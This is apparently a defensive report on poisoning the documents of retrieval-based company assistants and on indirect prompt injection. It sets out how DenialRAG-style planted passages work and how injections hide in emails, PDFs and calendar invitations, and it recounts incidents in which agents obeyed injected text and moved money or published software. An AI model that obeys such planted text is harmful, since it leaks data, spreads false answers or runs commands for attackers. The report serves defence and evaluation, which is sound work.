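They planted five texts for each question, and the assistant retrieved five passages. With Google's PaLM 2, the attack succeeded for 97% of questions from Natural Questions (a store of 2.7 million texts), 99% from HotpotQA (5.2 million) and 91% from MS MARCO (8.8 million). Although each store held millions of texts, the five planted ones filled between 89% and 100% of the places in the context, so the model often received no genuine evidence.

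A separate test fixed how many of the five retrieved passages were planted:

| Planted passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The top row is the most relevant to an outsider who files one ticket. The 97% result is hard to reproduce because Google has withdrawn PaLM 2. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports 62% on Natural Questions with GPT-4o mini.

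### DenialRAG

DenialRAG states the correct answer and then denies it. Most earlier attacks left the correct answer out, because it might prompt the assistant's model to recall what it already knew. The attacker knows the question, the correct answer and the false one, but nothing about the other documents or the assistant's software. The attacker uses a language model to pick out the question's key terms and write a passage that asserts the false answer, works in those terms, explains away the correct answer as an error in older sources, and closes by appealing to official records.

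In one example, the question is how many episodes a television season has. The correct answer is 23, but the planted passage gives 24 and claims that earlier lists counted a two-part finale as one episode. That claim could lead a model to discard 23, whether it learned the number in training or read it in another passage.

Zhurekbay and colleagues used 100 questions from each of the same three collections. They kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly before the attack, and retrieved five passages for each. They compared DenialRAG with four other attacks, each limited to one document. They tested four cheaper models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini) and four stronger ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash). The table shows results averaged over the three collections.

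| Attack | What the document does | Cheaper models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one text | Asserts the false answer | 55% | 43% |
| AuthChain | Supports it with invented experts | 74% | 49% |
| Plain instruction | Orders the model to give it | 78% | 58% |
| CorruptRAG | Presents it as an update | 77% | 65% |
| DenialRAG | Denies the correct answer and gives a reason | 84% | 53% |

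DenialRAG did best on the cheaper models, but its success rate fell the most on the stronger ones. On GPT-5.5, it succeeded for 31% to 44% of questions, while CorruptRAG succeeded for 69% to 91%. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a flat denial gives a strong model a definite claim to check against what it learned in training. That knowledge helps less against a supposed update, because the fact could have changed since then.

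To find out which part of the passage mattered, they altered one element at a time and repeated the test on four of the models:

| Version of the passage | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Full passage | 75% |
| Denial cut to one sentence | 71% |
| Correct answer denied but not named | 67% |
| Key terms from the question removed | 65% |
| Denial moved to the end | 63% |
| No denial | 58% |

Removing the denial lowered the attack's success rate by 17 percentage points, more than any other change. One sentence of denial was nearly as effective as the full explanation. These averages don't include GPT-5.5, so they can't show whether the denial helped or hurt the attack on that model.

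The scoring probably overstates the harm. An attack counted as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, so a model that mentioned both answers and rejected the false one would count as fooled. Success rates also vary between papers. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, CorruptRAG succeeded 85% of the time in the paper that introduced it and 44% in Zhurekbay and colleagues' test. The ranking of attacks within one table is more reliable than any single percentage.

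### Defences change which attack is strongest

Zhurekbay and colleagues also tried published defences. These are the success rates for GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions:

| Attack | No defence | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one text | 49% | 21% | 43% | 21% | 13% |
| AuthChain | 73% | 45% | 43% | 28% | 16% |
| Plain instruction | 86% | 25% | 75% | 15% | 14% |
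| CorruptRAG | 79% | 41% | 66% | 20% | 13% |
| DenialRAG | 84% | 46% | 48% | 33% | 12% |

InstructRAG tells the model to be sceptical of what it retrieves, which cut the plain instruction's success rate from 86% to 25% and left DenialRAG as the strongest attack. TrustRAG groups the passages and removes those that seem inconsistent with the others or with the model's own knowledge. It worked much better against DenialRAG than against the plain instruction. A company that tests defences against only one attack could therefore pick the wrong defence.

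AstuteRAG has the model compare the passages with what it already knows. It reduced the success rate of every attack on GPT-5.2 to between 4% and 12%, but attacks on GPT-5 mini still succeeded between 31% and 77% of the time. Even the GPT-5.2 result may not hold for a help desk, because no model learned the company's internal phone numbers in training.

### Four honest passages and one planted one

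In an invented example, Maria notices a suspicious payment and asks the help desk's assistant which number to call. The assistant's search returns five passages: a finance page, the staff handbook, two old tickets, and a ticket that an attacker filed last month. The correct number is extension 4410. In the planted ticket, the attacker gives an outside number and claims that 4410 stopped working when finance changed its phone system.

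If all four honest passages give 4410, the model has four statements against one, but only the planted passage explains the disagreement. The people who wrote the honest passages had never heard of the outside number, so they had no reason to deny it.

Many of the clean passages may also lack the correct answer. For example, the finance page might give the extension while the other three only warn staff about fraud. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Natural Questions benchmark, where the search usually returned only one passage with the correct answer. This explains why retrieving more passages did little against DenialRAG. On Mistral 7B, the attack succeeded for 87% of questions when the planted passage was alone and for 93% when it appeared among 19 clean passages.

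Adding passages that contain the correct answer works better. Zhang, Xin and colleagues expanded Natural Questions in two steps, and PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% and then to 3%, while CorruptRAG's fell from 88% to 50% and then to 20%. Part of the drop came from correct passages pushing planted ones out of the search results. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' own test with one planted text, extra correct passages reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14% but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%. Extra correct passages are evidently less effective against a text that explains away the correct answer, as CorruptRAG's does.

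### Voting

Passage isolation prevents the planted ticket's claim that 4410 no longer works from affecting answers based on the other passages. The software gives the model one passage at a time, collects the separate answers and chooses the most common one. In Maria's case, four answers give 4410 and one gives the outside number, so the software chooses 4410.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, developed this idea into RobustRAG, which can guarantee some answers. In the simplest version, the model picks from a fixed list of options. Suppose the honest passages give the leading answer v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂. An attacker who controls m of the retrieved passages can add at most m votes, so the result can't change if

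v₁ − v₂ > m

This holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. For Maria's question, with one planted passage, it gives:

| Honest passages that give 4410 | Vote | Is the answer guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 to 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | No |

The vote counts only passages that answer the question. If the finance page is the only genuine passage that gives the extension, it ties with the planted ticket, and the software must either guess or decline to answer. If the software declines, the planted ticket has acted as a blocker document. An attacker who files a second ticket gives the false answer a majority.

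Free-text answers are harder to count, because "4410" and "call extension 4410" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that enough answers share, and asks the model to respond from those keywords alone. A keyword counts only once per answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it within an answer.

With ten passages, one of them planted, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions. Many answers without a guarantee also stayed correct under the attacks they tested. Plain instructions and planted falsehoods succeeded for up to 97% of short-answer questions without their method, and for at most 15% with it. When half the passages were planted, the method could not guarantee any answers. These tests used small, old models.

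RobustRAG made answering 1.16 to 3.65 times slower. It usually reduced accuracy only slightly on questions without an attack. It is less suited to questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. Xiang and colleagues didn't test such questions, but Zhurekbay and colleagues did, using HotpotQA. With RobustRAG on Llama 3.1 8B, the DenialRAG attack succeeded 42% of the time on HotpotQA, compared with 18% on Natural Questions. All five attacks had success rates between 38% and 44% on HotpotQA, so some of these errors may have come from the defence separating facts that belong together.

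A simpler voting system in *SilentRetrieval* reduced attack success from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and 31.4% with ten. Adding hybrid search and re-ranking lowered it to 21.3%, but answers took 11 times as long. The voting system treated two answers as the same if their cosine similarity was above 0.85. This could be risky for phone numbers, since two sentences that differ by one digit may well score above 0.85.

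Voting can also reject genuine corrections, because counting answers doesn't distinguish a planted update from an honest one. If finance changes its extension and updates only its own page, the handbook and two old tickets outvote the correct number three to one.

Newer defences still depend on how many passages agree. *RAGSentinel* (2026) estimates what the honest majority of passages supports and builds a trusted context around it. *GuardRAG* (2026) looks for clusters of suspiciously similar passages. According to the paper, this method may remove genuine documents that closely agree, and it can weaken when the search returns only a few planted documents. A single planted ticket is therefore a difficult case for it.

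### Do benchmark questions resemble a company's questions?

PoisonedRAG and DenialRAG used short factual questions with known answers, and searched Wikipedia articles or web pages. An employee is more likely to ask how to do something or ask a follow-up question. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that attacks were less effective in conversations, because the software rewrites each question using the earlier messages and the planted text no longer matches it as well. Companies also repeat important facts in manuals, tickets and email, so a search is more likely to return the correct answer alongside the false one. These differences suggest that the published success rates are too high for a typical help desk.

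Other differences favour the attacker. A model may have learned in training how many episodes a television season has, but it won't have learned about last year's change to the expenses policy. Company facts change often, so a false update looks ordinary. Some facts, such as a supplier's bank details, may appear in only one document.

Longer answers aren't necessarily safer either. When Xiang and colleagues asked for short biographies and planted a falsehood in one of ten passages, the attack succeeded 86% of the time with Mistral 7B and 44% with Llama 2 7B.

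The objection is therefore a good reason not to apply a benchmark's percentage to a company, but it gives no reason to expect the company's own rate to be low. A company can measure that rate by planting false passages in a copy of its document store and asking questions its staff have asked. It should record how many genuine passages answer each question, because a fact that appears in only one document is the hardest to protect by voting.

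## Have these attacks been used outside research?

Yes, but confirmed losses are rare. In February 2026, an attacker used an injected instruction to help put unwanted software on developers' computers, and in May another attacker stole cryptocurrency worth about $150,000. Neither attack involved an assistant that searches an organisation's documents. Thousands of public web pages contain text meant to steer AI models, but hardly any of this text is a request for private data.

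### Four kinds of evidence

People who call these attacks "real" may have very different evidence in mind.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher's demonstration | The attack can work under the conditions of the test | Whether it works on other systems, and how often |
| A flaw that the vendor confirmed and fixed | Customers were using a product with the flaw | Whether anyone exploited it |
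| Injected text on a live page | Somebody has tried to steer a model | Whether any model obeyed |
| A confirmed victim | The attack did harm | How common the harm is |

In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney decided what would count as success before sending ordinary and injected emails through a program that summarises email, which makes the result more trustworthy. But Gibney, who works for the security company Forcepoint, tested only one summariser, and it had no protection against injection, so the result is weak evidence about commercial products.

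EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak are stronger evidence because Microsoft fixed all three in a product that companies were using. The same is true of CoSnitch, which Microsoft fixed in the consumer version of Copilot, but none of the four has a known victim.

### Searching the web for injected text

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the most detailed count. The researchers searched the pages at 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They found 27,860 matches, but many were in tutorials or articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers kept the 12,075 that were meant to instruct a model. These were on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000.

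The pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, websites). Site operators wrote 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in material that sites publish for others, such as job adverts, and only 2% were in comments and other posts by visitors. So people rarely planted injections on someone else's website, which is the case closest to an outsider attacking a help desk.

Khodayari and colleagues found more injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. About half were in HTTP headers, which contain technical information that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. An assistant that receives only the page's text doesn't receive these injections.

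Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with 2–3 billion pages, for injected instructions. It used software to find known phrases and its Gemini model to check whether each one was out of place on its page, and people then reviewed the results. Google reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but published no totals, so the increase could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

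Two security companies have reported injections they found through their own monitoring. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases and gives percentages for a larger collection without stating its size. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten pages that Forcepoint found by searching for four stock phrases. Both lists include a page with hidden text requesting a $5,000 PayPal payment. Neither company says how many pages it examined, so their results can't show how common injections are.

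### What the text asks for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted their 15,387 injections by purpose. Some have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Purpose | Injections | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | Produce random numbers or nonsense |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | Don't train on this page or reuse personal details |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | Include a particular word in the reply |
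| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Promotion | 1,521 | Praise a product, or cite this page |
| Data theft | 13 | Reveal the system instructions or a secret |

Only four of the 13 theft attempts targeted secrets, and the other nine targeted the model's own instructions. The disruption row includes 157 injected commands, such as one to delete a database. Many of the other requests in that row look like pranks or attempts to spoil the data of companies that copy websites, but the study doesn't count pranks separately.

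Harmful requests make up a larger share of Unit 42's collection, probably because a security company's monitoring concentrates on suspicious sites. Irrelevant output accounts for 28.6%, destroying data for 14.2%, getting past content checks for 9.5%, search manipulation for 8.1% and unauthorised payments for 6.2%. (Unit 42's chart gives 5.5% for content checks, but its slices come close to 100% only with the higher figure.)

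The most elaborate page in Unit 42's report advertises military-style glasses, with a fake discount and fake comments. It contains 24 injection attempts, hidden in different ways, that try to make an AI ad reviewer approve the advert. Unit 42 describes injection on the web as "actively weaponized", but it knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack fooled a working ad reviewer.

Two of Sewani's ten pages contain instructions meant to obtain payments, one to obtain an API key, one to delete files and one to send an agent to a site's administration page. The instructions on the other five are meant to promote a site, block answers or spoil the output. Sewani treats all ten as attacks, which seems too strong for some. One contains a request for a poem about corn. Another is labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani takes for a disguise, but the page may really be a joke. The page with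 the API key instruction also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking exercise.

Google reached a milder conclusion. Its example of attempted data theft was a website author's experiment, and it saw no significant use of the theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. Later reports suggest that some people are at least trying to make money. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) reports that hidden white-on-white text has also turned up in a US court filing.

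Searches for stock phrases miss text written for a particular target. EchoLeak's email read like an ordinary request to an employee, and a planted falsehood may contain no instruction. A web archive also doesn't include the private emails, tickets and shared files that a document assistant reads most.

### Tools for sale

Criminals have started to advertise software that writes injections. The security company Proofpoint watched closed criminal forums and found generators for emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. Proofpoint published these findings in *Notes from Underground* in July 2026, and Underhill (2026) bases the account of these tools in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* on that report.

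One tool hides white text on the white background of an email. Another produces a PDF of an ordinary-looking confidentiality agreement with an added instruction to send every spreadsheet to an outside address. VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, found nothing wrong with the PDF, since it contains nothing malicious apart from the text. Proofpoint doubts that an assistant would always read the part of the file that holds the instruction.

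The calendar tool's invitation resembles those that Nassi and colleagues used against Gemini. It appears in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, and its agenda contains an instruction to upload financial data and then delete the instruction. If the assistant obeyed, the deletion would leave less evidence for an investigator.

These adverts show that sellers expect buyers, but not that the tools work. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and had not seen attackers hide instructions in emails regularly or on a large scale. It suspects most criminals have little reason to change their methods while tricking people still works so well.

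### Confirmed losses

In December 2025, Cline, which makes a coding assistant, set up an AI model to sort the bug reports, or issues, that anyone can file on its GitHub page. According to Cline's post-mortem, the model could also run commands, so an attacker could make it do so by putting instructions in an issue's title. Security researcher Adnan Khan published details of the flaw on 9 February 2026.

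Eight days later, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an unknown attacker exploited it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. For eight hours, anyone who installed or updated the program also got OpenClaw without asking for it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to an injection in the title of a single issue. After the injection, the attacker exploited weaknesses in how Cline's build system handled cached files and credentials. In a statement collected by the AI Incident Database, Khan says the test used a copy of Cline's repository, not the original.

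LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. The number of affected machines could be lower, because one machine can download a program several times. Cline reports that nobody accessed user data and that no malicious code reached users. The second claim seems to depend on not counting OpenClaw as malicious. Cline's bot was a coding tool, but it resembled a help-desk assistant in that a model with tools read text submitted by strangers.

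In May 2026, an attacker took 3 billion DRB tokens, a cryptocurrency, from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values them at $150,000–200,000. The attacker used a Morse code message on the social network X to trick Grok and a second AI agent, Bankrbot, into making the transfer. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* adds that the attacker first gave the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer tools. Bankr, the company behind the second agent, says about 80% of the funds have come back. The attacker seems to have written to Grok directly, so this was at least partly direct injection.

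None of these incident reports, surveys or vendor statements names an organisation that lost data through a document assistant.

A case from December 2026 comes close to confirmed data theft. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that when a developer's AI agent made routine queries to the large Chinese cloud provider, some returned a long block of instructions to provide the user's login name, the address of the project's code, the agent's own instructions and other details that the queries didn't need.

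Alibaba Cloud acknowledged on 2 December that it had sent the text, which it described as a measure against suspected automated abuse. It promised to stop using prompts for such measures. The developer gave the company nothing. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether other users' agents gave it anything, and outsiders can't see what its servers received.

### What does "no evidence of exploitation" mean?

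Vendors often report that they have found no evidence of anyone exploiting a flaw they have just fixed. How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone would have noticed, and with document assistants there are several reasons why they might not:

- **The request looks legitimate.** The assistant searches files that the user may read, under the user's own name.
- **The logs may be incomplete.** A record that the assistant searched for "printer fault" doesn't help much if it leaves out the passages that came back.
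- **The customer may not see the traffic.** In parts of ReLeak, the data left from Microsoft's own servers, where customers couldn't look for it.

Suppose somebody thinks there is a probability p that attackers exploited a flaw, and that exploitation would have come to light with probability d. If nothing comes to light, p should fall to

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

If p is 20% and d is 90%, the estimate falls to about 2%. If d is only 10%, it falls to about 18%, so the lack of evidence barely changes the estimate. These figures are invented, and nobody has published a good estimate of d for any of these products.

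By the same reasoning, very widespread abuse is less likely. If each theft has a 1% chance of becoming public, ten thefts will all stay secret about 90% of the time, but 500 will less than 1% of the time. This assumes that the chances are independent, which may not be true, since a gap in one vendor's logs could hide all 500.

The known cases may also be the easiest to notice. Cline's unauthorised program was on a public download site, and transfers of cryptocurrency appear on a public ledger. But a company whose document is secretly copied still has the original, and may have no reason to investigate.

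### Do demonstrations exaggerate the risk?

There is a good case that research demonstrations overstate the real-world risk. Researchers choose the target, can rewrite the injected text until it works, and usually publish only the successes. Vendors have often fixed the flaw by the time the research is published. Proofpoint points out that real attackers have easier ways to make money. Most of the injections on the public web are crude.

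Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such text works. They ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injections. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied most often, at up to 8% of the time. When models also received information about the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

These low figures are good evidence that a typical injection on a web page will fail, but weaker evidence that an email written for one company's assistant will fail. Many of the web texts were pranks or messages to crawlers, and their authors had no particular assistant to test them on. Document assistants also often convert files to plain text, the format in which the models complied most.

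Google expects attempts to become more common and more sophisticated, because assistants can now do more for an attacker and criminals can use AI agents to automate attacks. For now, the sceptics have the stronger case on mass attacks through web pages. The surveys provide little evidence about targeted theft, because an attacker who emails one company leaves nothing on the public web for a crawler to find.

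## Which defences stop which harms?

Limiting what an assistant can do prevents data theft more reliably than training its model to recognise an attack. In a test from August 2026, an allowlist of destinations stopped every leak, and so did using one model to plan and another to read. A model trained to ignore injected instructions still leaked in about a third of trials. But neither successful defence would keep a false phone number out of an answer, so a company also needs controls on its documents.

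### On the document store

A company can clean, filter or rank documents before any model reads them. Cleaning can remove text that people can't see, such as instructions hidden in a web page's code. It takes few resources but doesn't stop instructions in plain view. Mu and colleagues also list access rules and filters for hostile text.

Tran and colleagues describe RAGRank, which includes a source's authority in its retrieval score. Suppose the help desk multiplies a passage's similarity score by 1 if staff wrote it and by 0.8 if an outsider did. A planted ticket that scored 0.78 now scores 0.62, so a wiki passage at 0.71 ranks above it.

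The weighting also lowers genuine tickets in the ranking, including customers' descriptions of how they fixed a fault. If no staff document covers the question, the planted ticket may still come first. Anything an attacker writes from a colleague's hijacked account also gets the full weight of 1.

Against planted falsehoods, passage voting has the strongest evidence, but it needs several honest passages that agree.

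Other tools trace a bad answer back to the documents that caused it. Tran and colleagues describe two, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, which look at how the search ranked each document, how relevant it was and how much it affected the output. These tools could make a planted ticket quicker to find, but somebody has to notice the bad answer first.

Mu and colleagues found that 28% of the research they reviewed was about poisoning attacks and 15% was about general defence frameworks. A company therefore has fewer tested defences to choose from than you might expect from the number of papers. Controls on the document store don't cover files that employees upload to the chat, web pages that the assistant opens, or instructions in a link, as in SearchLeak.

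### On the model: marking, training and classifiers

Text marking shows the model which words came from outside. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists it among the company's defences. Hines and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024, tried three forms:

- **Delimiting** puts special markers before and after the outside text.
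- **Datamarking** puts a special character between all its words.
- **Encoding** converts the whole passage into a code such as Base64.

In each case, the operator explains the mark in the instructions and tells the model not to obey any text that carries it. Datamarking repeats the mark at every word, whereas a role tag appears only at the edges of a passage and can be outweighed by the style of the text. Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2% on the GPT models of the time, with little effect on ordinary tasks. Encoding works only with a model strong enough to decode the text without mistakes.

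Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested a simpler form of marking that puts untrusted text in a separate channel. Their agent, which ran on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, held a secret, read an attacker's web page and then took a single action. On a set of disguised attacks, it leaked the secret in 38.8% of trials with the separate channel and 21.2% without it. The separate channel clearly didn't stop the leaks, but the difference may be chance, since identical runs in the study varied by about 13 percentage points.

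**Training.** SecAlign teaches a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. Its developers build examples that contain a user's request and a document with an injected instruction. Each example comes with two responses, a good one that answers the user and a bad one that obeys the injection. Training then increases

log P(good response) − log P(bad response)

compared with the same difference in the original model. The model therefore learns both to produce the good response and to avoid the bad one. In the developers' own tests, SecAlign brought the success rates of various attacks below 10%.

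On Rahman and Kim's disguised attacks, the SecAlign model still leaked in 32.5% of trials. To check their setup, they tried a standard injection, which the original model obeyed in all 20 trials and the SecAlign model never obeyed. SecAlign's resistance to familiar attacks evidently didn't carry over to the disguised ones. It also requires access to the model's parameters, so a company that rents a commercial model has to rely on whatever training the vendor has done.

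Operators can also write stricter instructions for the model. In the same study, a broad confidentiality rule reduced GPT-4o's leak rate from 31.9% to zero, but the rate was 48.8% with a narrower one. An operator can't easily tell in advance which version will work.

A classifier, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields, is a separate model that estimates whether a text contains an injection. Rahman and Kim's classifier caught all 80 disguised attacks and flagged none of the clean pages. They treat this as a best case because they had told the classifier what kinds of attack to look for. Attackers who adjust their text to the defence have beaten many published filters.

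False alarms are the main ongoing burden of using a classifier. Suppose the help desk receives 2,000 tickets a week, one of them malicious, and its classifier wrongly flags 1% of honest tickets. Staff then have about 20 honest tickets to check for every malicious one, and they may start releasing flagged tickets without reading them.

All three defences target instructions, so they do little against planted falsehoods or blocker documents that invent a legal risk.

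### How resistant are current models?

Anthropic publishes the most detailed scores. According to TechFeed, Anthropic now uses a benchmark it developed with the security company Gray Swan and the British and US governments' AI testing institutes. It has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and controlling a computer screen, and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. Claude Opus 5 followed the attacker's instructions 0.2% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 2.0% when the attacker had 15. The older Opus 4.8 did so 0.5% and 5.5% of the time.

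Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model at that point on the external benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. It also found that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

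OpenAI's results are harder to compare. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 seldom failed against attacks sent directly through the chat, but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content, as a planted document would. OpenAI published a single score for the earlier GPT-5.5, based on known attacks against connected services. VentureBeat found in June 2026 that Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. A company therefore can't rank the three vendors using the vendors' own documents.

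### Why the number of attempts matters

The formula for repeated questions to an assistant also applies to repeated attacks. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

An outsider who can file tickets for free can make 100 attempts in an afternoon. At the 99% resistance rate that a vendor could truthfully advertise for this model, about one of those attempts would be expected to succeed.

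Real attempts aren't independent. The table compares the formula's predictions, based on each single-attempt rate, with testers' results. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures from a VentureBeat report.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
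| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates every time, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Repeated attempts soon succeed on the easy ones and keep failing on the hard ones. Even so, the observed rates rise steeply, and a single-attempt score of 4.7% gives little indication that repeated attempts will reach 63%. Comparing rows from different benchmarks doesn't measure how much the models improved, because the attacks also changed.

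In the screen-control test, safeguards outside the model lowered the rate at which attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without those safeguards. Each score therefore applies to the setting tested, and Anthropic's three categories don't include searching a company's documents.

An attacker targeting the help desk doesn't see which attempts fail, so unless they practise on a copy of the same product, they can't improve their attempts as easily as a tester can.

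### On the plan of tool calls

CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) is designed to limit the harm from planted instructions, on the assumption that a model will sometimes obey them. It divides the work between two models. The planning model reads only the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a short program. The reading model extracts what the program needs from outside text, but has no tools.

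When Maria asks for a fix for her laptop and wants it emailed to Tom, the planning model writes a program like this:

1. Search the documents for connection faults on new laptops.
2. Have the reading model extract the steps that fix the fault.
3. Look up Tom's address in the staff directory.
4. Email the steps to that address.

Suppose the search returns a planted ticket that instructs the assistant to find old passwords and email them to an outsider. The ticket might mislead the reading model, but that model can only return text to step 2. The program contains no search for passwords and no second email, and the planning model never reads the ticket, so the ticket cannot make it add either.

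A fixed plan isn't enough if the attacker can change the values it uses. Suppose Maria had asked the assistant to email her thanks to "whoever solved this last time". The address would have to come from a ticket, which an attacker could have written. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and passes this record on to anything made from that value. Before each tool call, it checks the record against the company's rules.

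| Value in an email call | Where it came from | What a sensible rule would do |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's address | Maria's request and the staff directory | Allow it |
| The steps for the fix | A ticket, through the reading model | Allow them, because Tom may read that ticket |
| An address found only in a ticket | The ticket | Block the call or ask Maria |

With these protections, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, while the same kind of agent without them completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. Somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and if the rules are too strict, employees will get constant requests for approval.

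The loss is larger for tasks whose steps depend on what a document contains. If Maria asks the assistant to "do whatever the ticket says", the planning model can't write the program because it can't read the ticket. Help desks do a lot of this kind of work.

Rahman and Kim tested a simplified version that separated the two models but didn't track where values came from. It leaked the secret in none of 80 disguised attacks, largely because the model that read the page never had it. Nine of ten summaries of harmless pages were still useful, but the agent took only one step, which they say probably makes the loss of usefulness look smaller than it would be in longer tasks.

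Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues described in 2025, also labels data with how trustworthy it is and who may read it. FIDES chooses each step after seeing the results of the last one, whereas CaMeL's planning model writes its program from the request. FIDES can keep untrusted text out of the planning model's context by storing it in a named variable, and have a separate model answer narrow questions about it, such as whether a ticket mentions certificates.

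If the planning model reads the text itself, FIDES marks everything it does afterwards as untrusted, and the rules can then block it from sending email. This suits tasks whose next step depends on a document's contents, but if the model reads a ticket unnecessarily, the assistant can be left unable to finish the task.

Neither system checks whether the text is true. If a planted ticket gives false steps for fixing the laptop, CaMeL can email them to Tom without breaking any rule. The email could also include the attacker's link, unless another rule removes links that came from tickets.

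### On outbound traffic

With an allowlist, the software checks only where a request is going, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the planted document is. Rahman and Kim's allowlist reduced leaks to zero, but that result is true by definition because they counted a leak only when the secret reached a destination that wasn't on the list.

Checking what outgoing data looks like is a weaker defence. One such filter searched outgoing text for the secret and could decode several common encodings. When the attacker used encodings it couldn't decode, the secret got out in 33.3% of trials, the same rate as with no filter.

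An allowlist is practical when the assistant needs only a few destinations. The help desk could restrict email to the company's own addresses, but then the assistant couldn't reply to customers. If it could email anyone who has filed a ticket, it could email the attacker, who has filed one too. A safer rule allows email only to the customer whose ticket the employee has opened. An allowlist also fails if a permitted site forwards data elsewhere, which is how SearchLeak got past Microsoft's restriction.

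Many assistants have to open pages anywhere on the web, so they can't use a short list of approved addresses. Their software can instead refuse addresses that the model composed. It opens an address only if the full address existed before the model saw any private data, for example because the user typed it or a search engine returned it. An address with a ticket's text added to the end would fail this test. PromptArmor's theft from Rovo depended on this check being absent.

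In January 2026, OpenAI published a defence against data theft through links. Before ChatGPT opens a link by itself, software checks whether the exact address is in an index of public web pages. A separate crawler builds the index without access to users' conversations, so an address that contains somebody's private data shouldn't be in it. If the address isn't there, the agent has to try another page or the user sees a warning. Users therefore also get warnings for genuine pages that are new or private.

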